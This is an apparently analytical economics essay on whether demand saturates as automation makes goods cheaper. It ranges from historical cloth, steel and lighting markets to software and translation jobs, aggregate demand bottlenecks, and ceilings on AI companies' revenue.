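The last row follows from his estimates of the spread. The elasticity reaches one earlier when the spread is wider. For cloth, it reached one at less than a quarter of the ceiling.

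To predict employment, Bessen multiplies the estimated demand per person by the population, subtracts imports and divides by output per worker. The predictions follow the rise and fall of employment in all three industries over long periods. They miss the drop during the Great Depression, the extra car workers during the Second World War, and the sharp job losses in textiles after 1995 and steel after 1982.

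The fitted curve is also consistent with the timing of Bessen's account of cloth, in which the boom lasted more than a century. On that curve, productivity has to rise about ninefold from its 1810 level before the elasticity reaches one, which takes nearly 80 years at 2.9 percent a year. If the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, total employment keeps rising for about 120 years, until around 1930.

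The very high R² values are weaker evidence for the lognormal curve than they appear, because consumption and productivity both changed smoothly over time. Bessen also tried a simpler model that replaced productivity with the calendar year and its square. Its predictions correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for textiles, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for cars. Many smooth curves would therefore fit about as well as the lognormal one. The data still clearly reject a constant elasticity in all three industries.

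The exact elasticities and ceilings are less certain. The early elasticities come from years when people bought very little, which have little influence on the fit. When Bessen uses actual prices and wages instead of productivity, the estimated ceiling rises from 133 to 184 yards for cloth and from 0.68 to 1.32 tons for steel, with nearly as good a fit. So even with more than a century of data, the ceiling for steel is uncertain by about a factor of two.

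### Trade and income as rival explanations

Between 1958 and 2011, the number of American production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in woven cloth and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Imports explain some of the later losses, but Bessen notes that most of the decline came before imports were very large, so trade is a poor explanation for why employment stopped growing and began to fall.

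Trade limits the test. Bessen's figures include imported cloth but not the cloth in imported clothes, so he ends the cotton series in 1995, just before imports reached a third of the clothing market. He ends the steel series in 1982 for a similar reason. These cut-offs are sensible, and moving them slightly makes little difference, but they also exclude the years in which the model fits worst.

Rising incomes are harder to rule out as an explanation. Economists have long observed that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. That could explain the late decline in textile jobs, but not the 100-fold growth in American consumption of cotton cloth during the nineteenth century. Prices also changed much more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, GDP per head rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold. Bessen adds that each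 industry began to grow rapidly after a particular invention, such as the power loom in 1814 or Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913.

However, his model treats doubling wages as equivalent to halving the price. He finds no statistically significant additional effect of income, but the margins of error are wide. This matters for forecasts of AI, which might lower prices without raising wages. If higher wages contributed more to past demand than the model assumes, lower prices alone would create fewer jobs than they did in the past.

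Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, also tests the theory on computers. He expects demand for manufactured goods to be closer to its ceiling than demand for services, so computers should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing. Data for 1984 to 2007 seem to fit this prediction, with job losses in manufacturing industries that used more computers and a weak gain elsewhere. But the manufacturing losses disappear in a version of the analysis designed to isolate the effect of computers, so the evidence for the theory is weak.

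### New uses and the case of light

The ceiling on demand for a product can rise with new uses or fall with new substitutes. Steel, for example, has probably lost some of its market in cars and cans to aluminium since the 1970s.

A second use can also revive employment after it has started to fall. Suppose the hypothetical product in the table above has a second use with ten times the ceiling and a tenth of the p0. This use accounts for only 2 percent of sales when the price is 1. Employment peaks at about 54, falls to about 40 as the first market fills up, and then rises to about 61 when the price is low enough for the second use. A forecaster who took the first decline as permanent would set the ceiling on sales far too low.

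Artificial light is a real case of a market that kept expanding. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimate how demand in the United Kingdom changed over three centuries. On Bessen's curve, the elasticity can only decline as the price falls, but for light it rose sharply between the 1840s and the 1890s, peaked at 1.7, and then declined.

New groups of users probably explain much of the rise. Gas lighting was cheap to run, but many households couldn't afford the pipes until suppliers introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s. Kerosene lamps cost much less to install and gave poorer households more light from the 1860s. A model that includes only the price of light would leave out both changes.

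Total consumption of light grew 500-fold in the nineteenth century, while the price fell more than 30-fold. Fouquet and Pearson's figures for the full two centuries imply that consumption grew another 80-fold in the twentieth, while the price fell up to 100-fold. A forecaster in 1900 who extended the earlier relationship between price and use would have expected consumption to grow several thousandfold, while one who thought that people already had enough light would have missed the 80-fold increase.

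Researchers disagree about whether demand for light is leveling off. Nautilus' *Drowning in Light* describes work by Jeff Tsao, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, whose data cover three centuries and six continents. He found that people use proportionally more light as its price falls, an elasticity of one. By his estimate, the world has spent a constant 0.72 percent of GDP on light for 300 years. Fouquet and Pearson consider a constant elasticity unlikely across such different stages of development.

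The British data support them, since light's share of income fell roughly sevenfold, as described earlier. A single line through quantities that differ by factors of many thousands can fit well overall and still miss a sevenfold change in one country. Tsao's group allows for a ceiling. According to a passage quoted in Per Square Mile's *Drowning in Light* (2014), the group thinks developed countries may be near saturation, but that the limit could also be ten or more times higher.

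More recent evidence from energy use suggests that the elasticity of demand for light is now below one. If lamps become 10 percent more efficient and energy use stays the same, people must be using about 10 percent more light, so the elasticity is about one. If energy use falls, the elasticity is lower. The International Energy Agency finds that the first wave of LED lamps reduced energy use worldwide.

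### Software

Software has some of the best recent data among the products that AI makes cheaper. According to Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown faster, at about 9.3 percent a year. Bessen concludes that demand is still elastic, although it could eventually level off as demand for cloth did.

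Growing employment alone doesn't show this, because companies also buy more software for reasons other than its price. To measure AI's effect on employment, one would need to know how many developers would have had jobs without it. Suppose output had kept growing at 9.3 percent a year while productivity growth rose from 3.9 to 6.0 percent. Growth in developer jobs would then have slowed from about 5 percent a year to about 3 percent. AI would have reduced employment compared with the earlier trend, even though jobs kept increasing.

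In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), US Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto found a slowdown of this kind in occupations that rely heavily on programming, which employ about 3.7 percent of American workers. Employment in these occupations grew by 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by only about 1 percent a year afterwards. In the industries that employ the most coders, growth fell from 6 percent to roughly zero. The slowdown remains when they leave out the Covid period or the years 2022 and 2023.

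Part of the slowdown in coder employment growth came from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. After adjusting for this, Crane and Soto still find that coder employment grows about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. The adjustment may hide some benefits of AI, though, because cheaper software should help software companies expand.

The two studies seem to conflict, since Bessen's count of developers grew by more than 5 percent a year after 2022. They probably differ because Crane and Soto also count other occupations, including computer programmers, whose numbers have been falling for decades.

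Neither study settles whether demand for software is elastic. Demirer and colleagues found that the full range of AI coding tools raised software releases by 30 percent. If releases are a fair measure of output, customers must buy 30 percent more software for the same number of developers to keep their jobs. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more strongly in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Data from the first few years may therefore understate how elastic demand is.

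### Translation and other services

Translators have done worse than developers. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), drawing on a comparison of 695 local labour markets after the Google Translate app came out in 2010, reports that translator employment declined in parts of the United States where more people used Google Translate. Translators' share of American employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that demand on online freelance markets has fallen by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation.

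These figures count workers and freelance jobs rather than translated words, so they don't show that demand for translation has reached a ceiling. Free software has presumably increased the number of translated words a great deal. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that cheaper tasks raise employment in an occupation only if demand is elastic and human skill is hard to replace. Translation may well meet the first condition but not the second. For example, when software translates a speech at a public event, the audience gets a translation without anyone hiring an interpreter.

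The British translators' institute ITI (2026) warns that clients often cannot judge a translation's quality, so they choose by price, and cheap services may push out better ones. Falling spending on translation could then partly reflect worse translations rather than saturated demand.

Bessen thinks demand for finance, health care and other services may be highly elastic today. He expects the elasticity to change little over 10 or 20 years if AI serves the same markets as earlier computer systems, but says these markets could become saturated after that.

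That timing depends on how fast costs fall. Demand for cloth took nearly 80 years to go from an elasticity of about 2 to one of 1, while productivity grew 2.9 percent a year, or about ninefold in total. If AI halved the cost of a service every two years, the cost would fall by the same factor in less than seven years. A service that began as far below its ceiling as cloth did in 1810, and followed the same demand curve, could therefore go from adding jobs to losing them within a ten-year forecast.

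## Whether demand for output as a whole can level off

People who have enough of one product usually spend their money on another, so demand for cloth can stop growing while total demand keeps rising. Forecasters who expect total demand to fall behind production often treat three claims as one: that people may come to want no more of anything, that they may want more but mainly of goods whose output grows slowly, and that income may move to people and firms that consume little of it. Each claim needs its own evidence and affects a different part of a forecast.

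### Keynes's forecast of satisfied wants

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. People would then need to do so little work that he suggested sharing it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. According to Pecchi and Piga in *Revisiting Keynes*, he also expected people to lose the desire to consume for its own sake.

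The prediction about living standards has held up well. At the long-run US growth rate of about 2 percent a year, income per person rises 6.7-fold between 1930 and 2026. But the average week in American private companies is still about 34 hours, so the prediction about work has not held up. If people had wanted only a 1930 standard of living, a 45-hour week in 1930 could have shrunk to about seven hours by now.

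Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, noting that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. If so, typical workers have never become rich enough to test Keynes's idea. But inequality can only be part of the explanation, because rich households still spend much more than average ones, even if they save a larger share of their income.

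The other explanation is that people keep finding new things to want. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) lists air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as things earlier generations never imagined. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines economists in the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire, where the only consumer good is the horse. They could estimate how much people gain from more horses, but that estimate would not help them value antibiotics.

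Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, expresses this as a formula. If the benefit from any one good can never exceed ū, then N goods can provide a benefit of at most N × ū, so the ceiling on the total rises with every new good. Invention may not need to speed up for growth to continue, since Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, derives conditions under which a constant number of new goods per year keeps measured GDP growing.

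Putting a fixed ceiling on total consumption means assuming that people will stop inventing goods that anyone wants. Nobody can rule that out for 2060, but there was no sign of it in the past century.

### When faster production slows measured growth

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by that good's share of spending. Those shares change over time, so a good can become far more plentiful while its weight shrinks, as happened with light.

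In Trammell's example, food output grows by 5 percent a year, and then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, an extra unit of it is worth less and less compared with an extra quartet, so spending shifts to quartets. GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, although people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and have music as well.

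The same model also covers the case where automation speeds up food production. In one version of Trammell's formula, c units of either good give a benefit of 1 − 1/(1 + c), which never exceeds 1, and an extra unit adds 1/(1 + c)². If relative prices match these extra benefits, spending on each good is proportional to c/(1 + c)². Suppose people start with 10 units of food and one of quartets, and growth in food production jumps from 5 to 30 percent a year.

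| Years after the jump | Food output | Quartet output | Food's share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 25% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 37 | 1.05 | 9% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 138 | 1.10 | 3% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 1,900 | 1.22 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Over the 20 years, food output rises 190-fold and measured GDP rises by about 65 percent. If nobody had invented quartets and food had kept growing at 5 percent, GDP would have risen by 165 percent, but people would have been worse off.

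This slowdown resembles Baumol's cost disease, but it can happen even when machines can do all the work. In Baumol's example of a string quartet, robots could replace the musicians and the slowdown would still occur if the supply of performances grew slowly. So measured GDP may not grow rapidly even if production is fully automated.

Trammell gives a more extreme example, in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, one after another. People always spend their money on the goods that are still scarce. Readers, for instance, can open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* but pay for new books. GDP growth stays constant forever, even though output of each good eventually becomes infinite.

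New goods can also raise growth if their output grows faster than average, as it has for semiconductors. But Trammell suggests that they might often lower it, because researchers have to divide their effort among more goods and because producers who learn by doing learn slowly while they make only a few units.

How much this will matter after full automation is very uncertain. Trammell's middle 50% range for the peak growth rate is ten to a trillion times today's rate. He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human contact, will permanently hold GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. Taking both into account, he puts even odds on growth peaking at no more than about ten times today's rate.

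Changing weights do create a ceiling when a good is in fixed supply. If quartet output in the example never grows, measured GDP can rise by only another 37 percent, however much food the machines produce. This ceiling limits measured GDP more than it limits how well people live. Trammell points out that banning the rental of beaches would remove one such bottleneck and let measured growth take off, even though people would lose the beaches.

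### How spending shares change with income

The calculations with CES functions in earlier sections let spending shares respond to prices but not to income, so someone who becomes ten times richer at unchanged prices buys ten times as much of everything. Nobody actually has such preferences, which economists call homothetic.

American households spent about 43 percent of their budgets on food in 1901 and about 13 percent a century later. Health care spending rose from 5 percent of US GDP in 1960 to about 18 percent now. Rising incomes account for some of both changes, but relative prices, new treatments and an ageing population also affected health spending, so the raw shares don't isolate the effect of income.

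Investment, as well as consumer demand, changes sectors' shares of the economy. García-Santana, Pijoan-Mas and Villacorta compared countries at different stages of development and found that industry's share rises and then falls as countries get richer. The investment rate follows the same path. Investment goods contain more manufacturing and fewer services than consumer goods do, and changes in investment explain half of the rise and fall in industry's share.

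An AI-driven boom in building data centres and robots would shift spending back towards goods whose output can grow quickly. If investment goods grow by 30 percent a year and consumption by 1 percent, GDP grows by 6.8 percent when investment is a fifth of output and by 15.5 percent when it is half. Trammell's examples leave out this shift because the people in them consume everything they produce.

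Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. One reason they give is that double-digit growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated. They expect spending to move instead towards messy jobs, services that people value for the human contact, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. Another reason is that somebody has to buy the output.

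### A shrinking consumer market

Most growth models assume that consumers will buy whatever the economy can produce. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), drops this assumption. As the BIS describes it, the model has two kinds of household, workers and capital owners, and AI can take over a rising share of tasks. Firms pay for further innovation only if they expect the profits to cover the cost.

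The bottleneck develops in four steps:

1. Firms automate tasks, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital.
2. Workers would have spent that income on consumer goods, but much of it now goes into AI investment. Investment's share of output rises and consumption's share falls.
3. Firms that earn their profits from consumers expect a smaller market for the next innovation.
4. Some innovations no longer pay for themselves, so automation stalls even though the technology could go further.

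Rungcharoenkitkul sets markups, product turnover and the lifetime of profits from innovation to standard values, and matches the starting labour share and interest rate to existing estimates. The four scenarios differ in the scope of automation and in how strongly innovation depends on consumers. The last column shows the natural interest rate, the real rate at which the economy uses its full capacity without inflation rising.

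| Scenario | Output growth | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | stays at 2% a year | unchanged |
| Bounded boost | rises by a fixed margin and stays there | rises |
| Transformative AI | keeps accelerating | rises |
| Demand bottleneck | rises, then falls below 2% | rises, then falls below its starting level |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero with transformative AI. It falls less in the demand bottleneck scenario, but more than in the other two scenarios.

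The bottleneck scenario shows that growth could slow for lack of customers, but not how likely this is. Suppose output is 100 and consumers buy 80 of it. If output doubles while consumption's share halves to 40 percent, consumers still buy 80. The consumer market shrinks only while its share of output falls faster than output grows. If the share settles at any level above zero, the market again grows as fast as output. Innovation could still stay depressed if its cost also rises with output, because consumer sales would then be smaller relative to that cost.

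A growth model described by VoxEU gives some support to the link between sales and innovation, because firms in it have more reason to do research when they expect their customer base to grow. But those customers can be other firms. The BIS reports that the five largest cloud companies are set to spend more than a trillion dollars on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026, which rewards chip designers whether or not consumers are buying more. It also warns that this spending is growing faster than the cloud companies' earnings, so they will eventually need customers of their own. The result depends heavily on how far AI profits depend on consumers, which the BIS lists among the uncertain parameters.

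### Investment is also demand

Spending on a power station counts toward GDP just as spending on dinner does, so total demand doesn't fall if the owners of capital invest the income that workers have lost. Capital Economics adds that when automation eliminates the revenue of a middleman such as a travel agency, the middleman's customers save that money and can spend it elsewhere.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that automation's effect on demand depends on policy. In their model, workers spend all their wages, while capital owners also value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. If the central bank does nothing, automation moves income from workers to capital owners, sales weaken, firms cut investment, and output falls even though productivity has risen. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, firms invest heavily to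 use the new technology. Workers' consumption later rises too, because the increase in production more than makes up for their smaller share of it.

The central bank may not always be able to keep everyone employed. Early in the boom, full employment requires lower real wages, and since firms rarely cut pay, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak consumer demand may push the natural interest rate below zero, and the central bank can't easily cut its own rate that far. Fornaro and Wolf suggest supplementing monetary policy with employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, and stress that they aren't predicting a slump.

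Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, finds that the same shift in income can support an investment boom. As capital owners gain income, they save more of it, which lowers the return that investors require and helps sustain the high share prices that drive rapid investment. But the boom lasts only while investors believe in it. Redistribution towards savers can therefore raise or lower output, and a forecaster can't tell which from the fall in labour's share alone.

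### When weaker demand could make output fall

Imas works out how extreme conditions would have to be for growth to turn negative, starting from an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital. Everyone eats fish and coconuts, and each owner wants at most 10 of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day in total, so machines that could supply 10,000 stand mostly idle.

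The model behind this story leaves out investment at first, so output equals what people buy:

output = baseline spending / (1 − average propensity to consume)

Baseline spending is spending that doesn't depend on income, and the propensity to consume is the fraction of each extra dollar of income that people spend. In Imas's example, the propensity is 0.9 for workers, who receive 60 percent of income, and 0.2 for owners, who receive the rest. The average, weighted by income share, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100.

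AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. People already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. The average propensity to consume falls to 0.235, and output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. The table applies Imas's equation to other levels of baseline spending.

| Baseline spending after prices fall | Output shrinks if labour's share drops below |
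|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 | never |

With Imas's figure of 40, the economy shrinks if labour's share falls by just under three percentage points. The example is hard to believe as a long-run forecast, because labour's share of US private business income fell by about seven points between 1950 and 2023 and output still grew several times over. If cheaper goods and new products roughly double baseline spending, output grows even if wages disappear.

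Imas then adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output. After labour's share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to keep the economy at its original size. If investment doesn't rise, output falls to about 37. Imas considers 50 percent unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. That share would be high, but China has invested around 40 percent of its GDP or more for about two decades, and machines that can replace most workers might well create more profitable projects.

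Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell and colleagues, in which the danger is too little saving. Young workers' savings from their wages pay for the economy's capital. As durable software accumulates, it competes with the people who write new code, so wages and savings fall. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then drops to 4.2 percent below its starting level, with 65 percent less capital. When people save much more of their wages, the same technology makes them permanently better off.

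Imas concludes that negative growth is unlikely because it would require nearly complete automation, owners who want nothing new and governments that do nothing. A public fund that pays dividends to everyone, as Alaska's does, could sustain both spending and investment. Imas still expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

### Ceilings and weights in a forecast

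A model should represent satiation as a separate ceiling on demand for each product. A model of the whole economy also needs a rate at which new products arrive, because that rate determines how fast total demand can rise. Setting the rate to zero imposes a ceiling on GDP, which is unreasonable even if the ceiling on each product is reasonable.

A forecaster should account for the shift towards slow-growing goods by recalculating the spending shares used as weights as prices and incomes change, and should add a ceiling only for goods whose supply is fixed. A CES function with σ below one already moves spending away from goods that become cheaper, so lowering the result again because "people will spend the money elsewhere" counts that part of the shift twice.

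Redistribution also changes how much different kinds of spending count towards demand. In Imas's equation, labour's share determines the weight of workers' and owners' spending habits in the average, and in the BIS model redistribution changes the split between consumption and investment. A shift of income towards owners can hold output below what the economy could produce, but it becomes a lasting ceiling only if owners want nothing more and investment can't absorb their savings. A forecaster might reasonably include such a slump as one scenario over five years. To make it permanent in a forecast to 2060, the forecaster must also assume that governments and central banks will fail to fix it for decades.

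## How large the market for automation itself can become

Companies that sell automation collect only part of what it is worth to their customers, so forecasts of their revenue need a separate ceiling. Forecasters usually use the total wages now paid for work that machines could do, reasoning that nobody will pay more for automation than the workers cost.

As Anthropic prepared to list its shares, it planned to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026). A total addressable market is the annual revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Anthropic's figure is so large because it counts human labour rather than spending on software, as Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*.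 For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year.

### The wages paid for cognitive work

Nolan quotes a critic who calls the claim absurd because the US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. But Anthropic sells its models in many countries, and world GDP is about $120 trillion.

If labour receives 60 percent of GDP, as Korinek and colleagues assume, total pay in the United States is about $19.5 trillion. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of workers, and that share of total pay is about $12 trillion. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, which gives $11 trillion. In the national accounts, employees' pay and benefits are only a little over half of GDP, partly because the income of the self-employed is counted separately. Using that lower share would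 reduce the $12 trillion estimate to between $10 and $11 trillion. But cognitive workers earn more than average, so their share of pay is larger than their share of jobs, which would raise the estimate.

A world estimate is much rougher. If labour receives half of world GDP and half of that pays for cognitive work, wages for cognitive work total $30 trillion, which matches Anthropic's reported figure. The figure is therefore plausible as an estimate of the wages at stake, but sellers of AI may collect only a small part of them. If robots could also do physical work, the upper bound would double to $60 trillion.

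The wage bill limits revenue from automation only if the amount of work stays the same. Suppose an insurer pays staff $1 million a year to process claims. If AI processes the same claims, the insurer has no reason to pay more than $1 million a year for it, and will pay less if staff still have to check the results. The limit can also fall if displaced staff accept lower pay, because AI then has to cost less than the new wage.

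### Competition and the cost of computing

When several companies sell similar models, competition pushes the price down from the wage towards the cost of computing. For a task that costs $55 in labour and 50 cents in computing, as in an earlier example, a fully competitive price would be less than 1 percent of the wage. At that ratio, AI could take over all $12 trillion of American cognitive work and bring in only about $110 billion a year.

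Anthropic and OpenAI together already earn more than that, although their models do only a small part of this work. This is probably partly because real tasks use much more computing than the example assumes, partly because the companies charge well above cost, and partly because customers are buying work that they never paid people to do.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how quickly a model loses revenue after launch. On the platform that supplied the data, total sales grew fast enough to keep the median version's revenue roughly level. Measured against the slower growth of developers' own revenue, the median version loses 67 to 78 percent of its revenue in the first year. A model that cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train would need annual revenue of roughly $0.3 to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay that cost. Industry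 revenue can still keep growing because customers who leave one model usually move to another, often from the same company.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, also put pressure on prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite March 2026 polling in which fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used an open model. Open models have become much more common on low-cost services that route requests to different models, and these services tend to attract heavy users. Carollo and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computing cost of a given task falls to a twentieth in under three years.

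Prices may fall unevenly. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), a presentation on AI as a business, forecasts that costs will fall for basic products but will be harder to reduce for premium ones, where powerful models replace highly paid labour. Sellers of premium products can also keep higher margins, especially if they build the products around a client's own data. Revenue would come close to the wage bill only if most cognitive work stayed in this premium market.

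### When a task becomes 20 times cheaper

Even when the price equals cost, revenue can rise if people buy enough extra work. In the exact CES formula from earlier, the change in revenue depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The figures below are illustrative arithmetic and don't come from a published forecast.

If tasks with a cost share of s become cheaper by a log gain of a, their new share of spending is

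new share = s·e^(−(1−σ)a) / [1 − s + s·e^(−(1−σ)a)]

Real spending on the tasks then changes by a factor of

(new share / s) × output gain

This example uses s = 0.18, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, and a 20-fold fall in cost, so a = 3.0. At σ = 0.5, the tasks' share falls to 0.040/0.860, or 4.7 percent. Output rises 1.35-fold, so real spending on the tasks falls to (0.047/0.18) × 1.35 = 0.35 times its old level. The last column applies this result to the US economy, where 18 percent of GDP is about $5.9 trillion.

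| σ | New share of spending | Output | Amount of this work bought | Real spending on it | US spending, in today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 1.35 times | 5 times | 0.35 times | $2.1 trillion |
| 1 | 18% | 1.71 times | 20 times | 1.71 times | $10 trillion |
| 1.5 | 50% | 2.64 times | 55 times | 7.3 times | $43 trillion |

Spending stays level when σ is about 0.83. This break-even value is below one because the economy has grown, so a smaller share of it can be worth as much as before.

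With σ at 0.5, AI companies' revenue could still rise for years. They start with almost none of the $5.9 trillion, so their sales can grow as people hand over tasks, even while total spending on those tasks falls to $2.1 trillion. With σ at 1.5, spending on the same tasks ends up larger than today's entire US economy, and current wages would be far too low a ceiling for a forecast. The evidence discussed earlier on broad categories of work favours a σ below one, but it covers a fixed list of tasks better than new uses.

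### What AI companies earn and spend

AI companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to the company filing summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The research firm Sacra puts the company's recorded revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent.

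Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to stronger competition, including from OpenAI, and to model versions that customers disliked. He expects growth to pick up. But OpenAI slowed too. It had indicated a run rate of $70 billion for September, but the actual figure was $50 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

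*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The latest figures add up to about $131 billion, so revenue has grown at a rate of roughly 2.4-fold a year since August, compared with more than fourfold in 2025. A few months of slower growth are weak evidence of a ceiling, particularly because the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of models sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI includes only its own share.

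Spending commitments are much larger than revenue. Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease $900.9 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing capacity and supporting infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The five largest cloud companies planned to invest more than a trillion dollars over 2025 and 2026. You and Bye cite an estimate of almost $200 billion a year for the entire generative AI market. Much of the cloud companies' investment becomes revenue for chip makers. Adding chip sales to AI developers' revenue would count some money twice, because developers pay for the chips out of what their customers pay them.

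### When extrapolated revenue passes the wage bill

If frontier AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will match the size of the current world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye. They call the calculation very naive and use it to show that either growth slows within that time or AI reshapes the economy.

Epoch AI earlier extrapolated each company's revenue separately, with OpenAI growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The two projections crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion. Anthropic actually passed that level sooner and had reached $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI was close to its projection in August but has since fallen behind it. The projection implied about $60 billion by the end of November.

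The table extends these trends until they pass the wage bounds estimated above and adds two slower paths. The first follows ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose revenue took five years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. The second follows Anthropic's reported ambition of almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. Reaching that level at the end of 2030 would require growth of only about 24 percent a year from its current run rate.

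| Path | Passes US cognitive wages ($12 trillion) | Passes world cognitive wages ($30 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone, tenfold a year | early 2029 | mid-2029 |
| Both companies, threefold a year | late 2030 | late 2031 |
| OpenAI alone, 3.4-fold a year | spring 2031 | around the end of 2031 |
| Both companies at ByteDance's pace | 2036 | 2038 |
| Anthropic alone, at the pace of its reported target | about 2050 | 2054 |

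The bounds differ by a factor of 2.5, but on the three fast paths this moves the date by a year or less. The growth rate matters far more. (Wages will also rise over time, which would delay the last date by several years and hardly affect the first three.)

Other trends become impossible to sustain at about the same time. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* extrapolates staff numbers and finds that Anthropic would have 9.4 million employees in 2033, more than the entire US technology industry employs. OpenAI's projections, published the same day, showed much slower growth than its past trend.

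Investors don't need revenue anywhere near the wage bill, but they do need a lot:

- Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, estimate that Anthropic would need $519 billion a year by 2031 to justify a valuation of $2 trillion. (Compounding $2 trillion at 10 percent for five years, with their other assumptions, gives nearer $640 billion.)
- *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) puts the combined requirement for frontier companies at $2.79 trillion by year ten, or $733 billion if investors accept a lower return and profit margins are higher.
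- For the whole AI industry, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* arrives at $5 trillion in ten years.

Five trillion dollars is only a sixth of the world's cognitive wages, but it looks much harder to reach if prices fall to cost. If the σ = 0.5 example is applied to world GDP, total spending on the automated tasks is about $7.6 trillion, and the industry would have to collect two thirds of that to reach $5 trillion.

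### From revenue to the pace of automation

AI developers pay for computing with revenue and with money raised on the promise of future revenue. More computing lets them train better models and serve more customers, which brings in more revenue. You and Bye describe this as a feedback loop, and a ceiling on revenue weakens it.

Suppose developers spend a fixed share of revenue on computing, and each year revenue triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Even if chips don't improve, the useful computing developers can buy grows ninefold a year. If revenue then levels off, useful computing grows only threefold a year, which is half as many doublings. If the rate at which machines take over tasks is proportional to the number of doublings per year, that rate also halves. In the earlier calculation with σ at 0.3, machines had to take over 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year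 for output per worker to grow 13 percent a year. If they take over only 4 percent, growth falls to about 6 percent.

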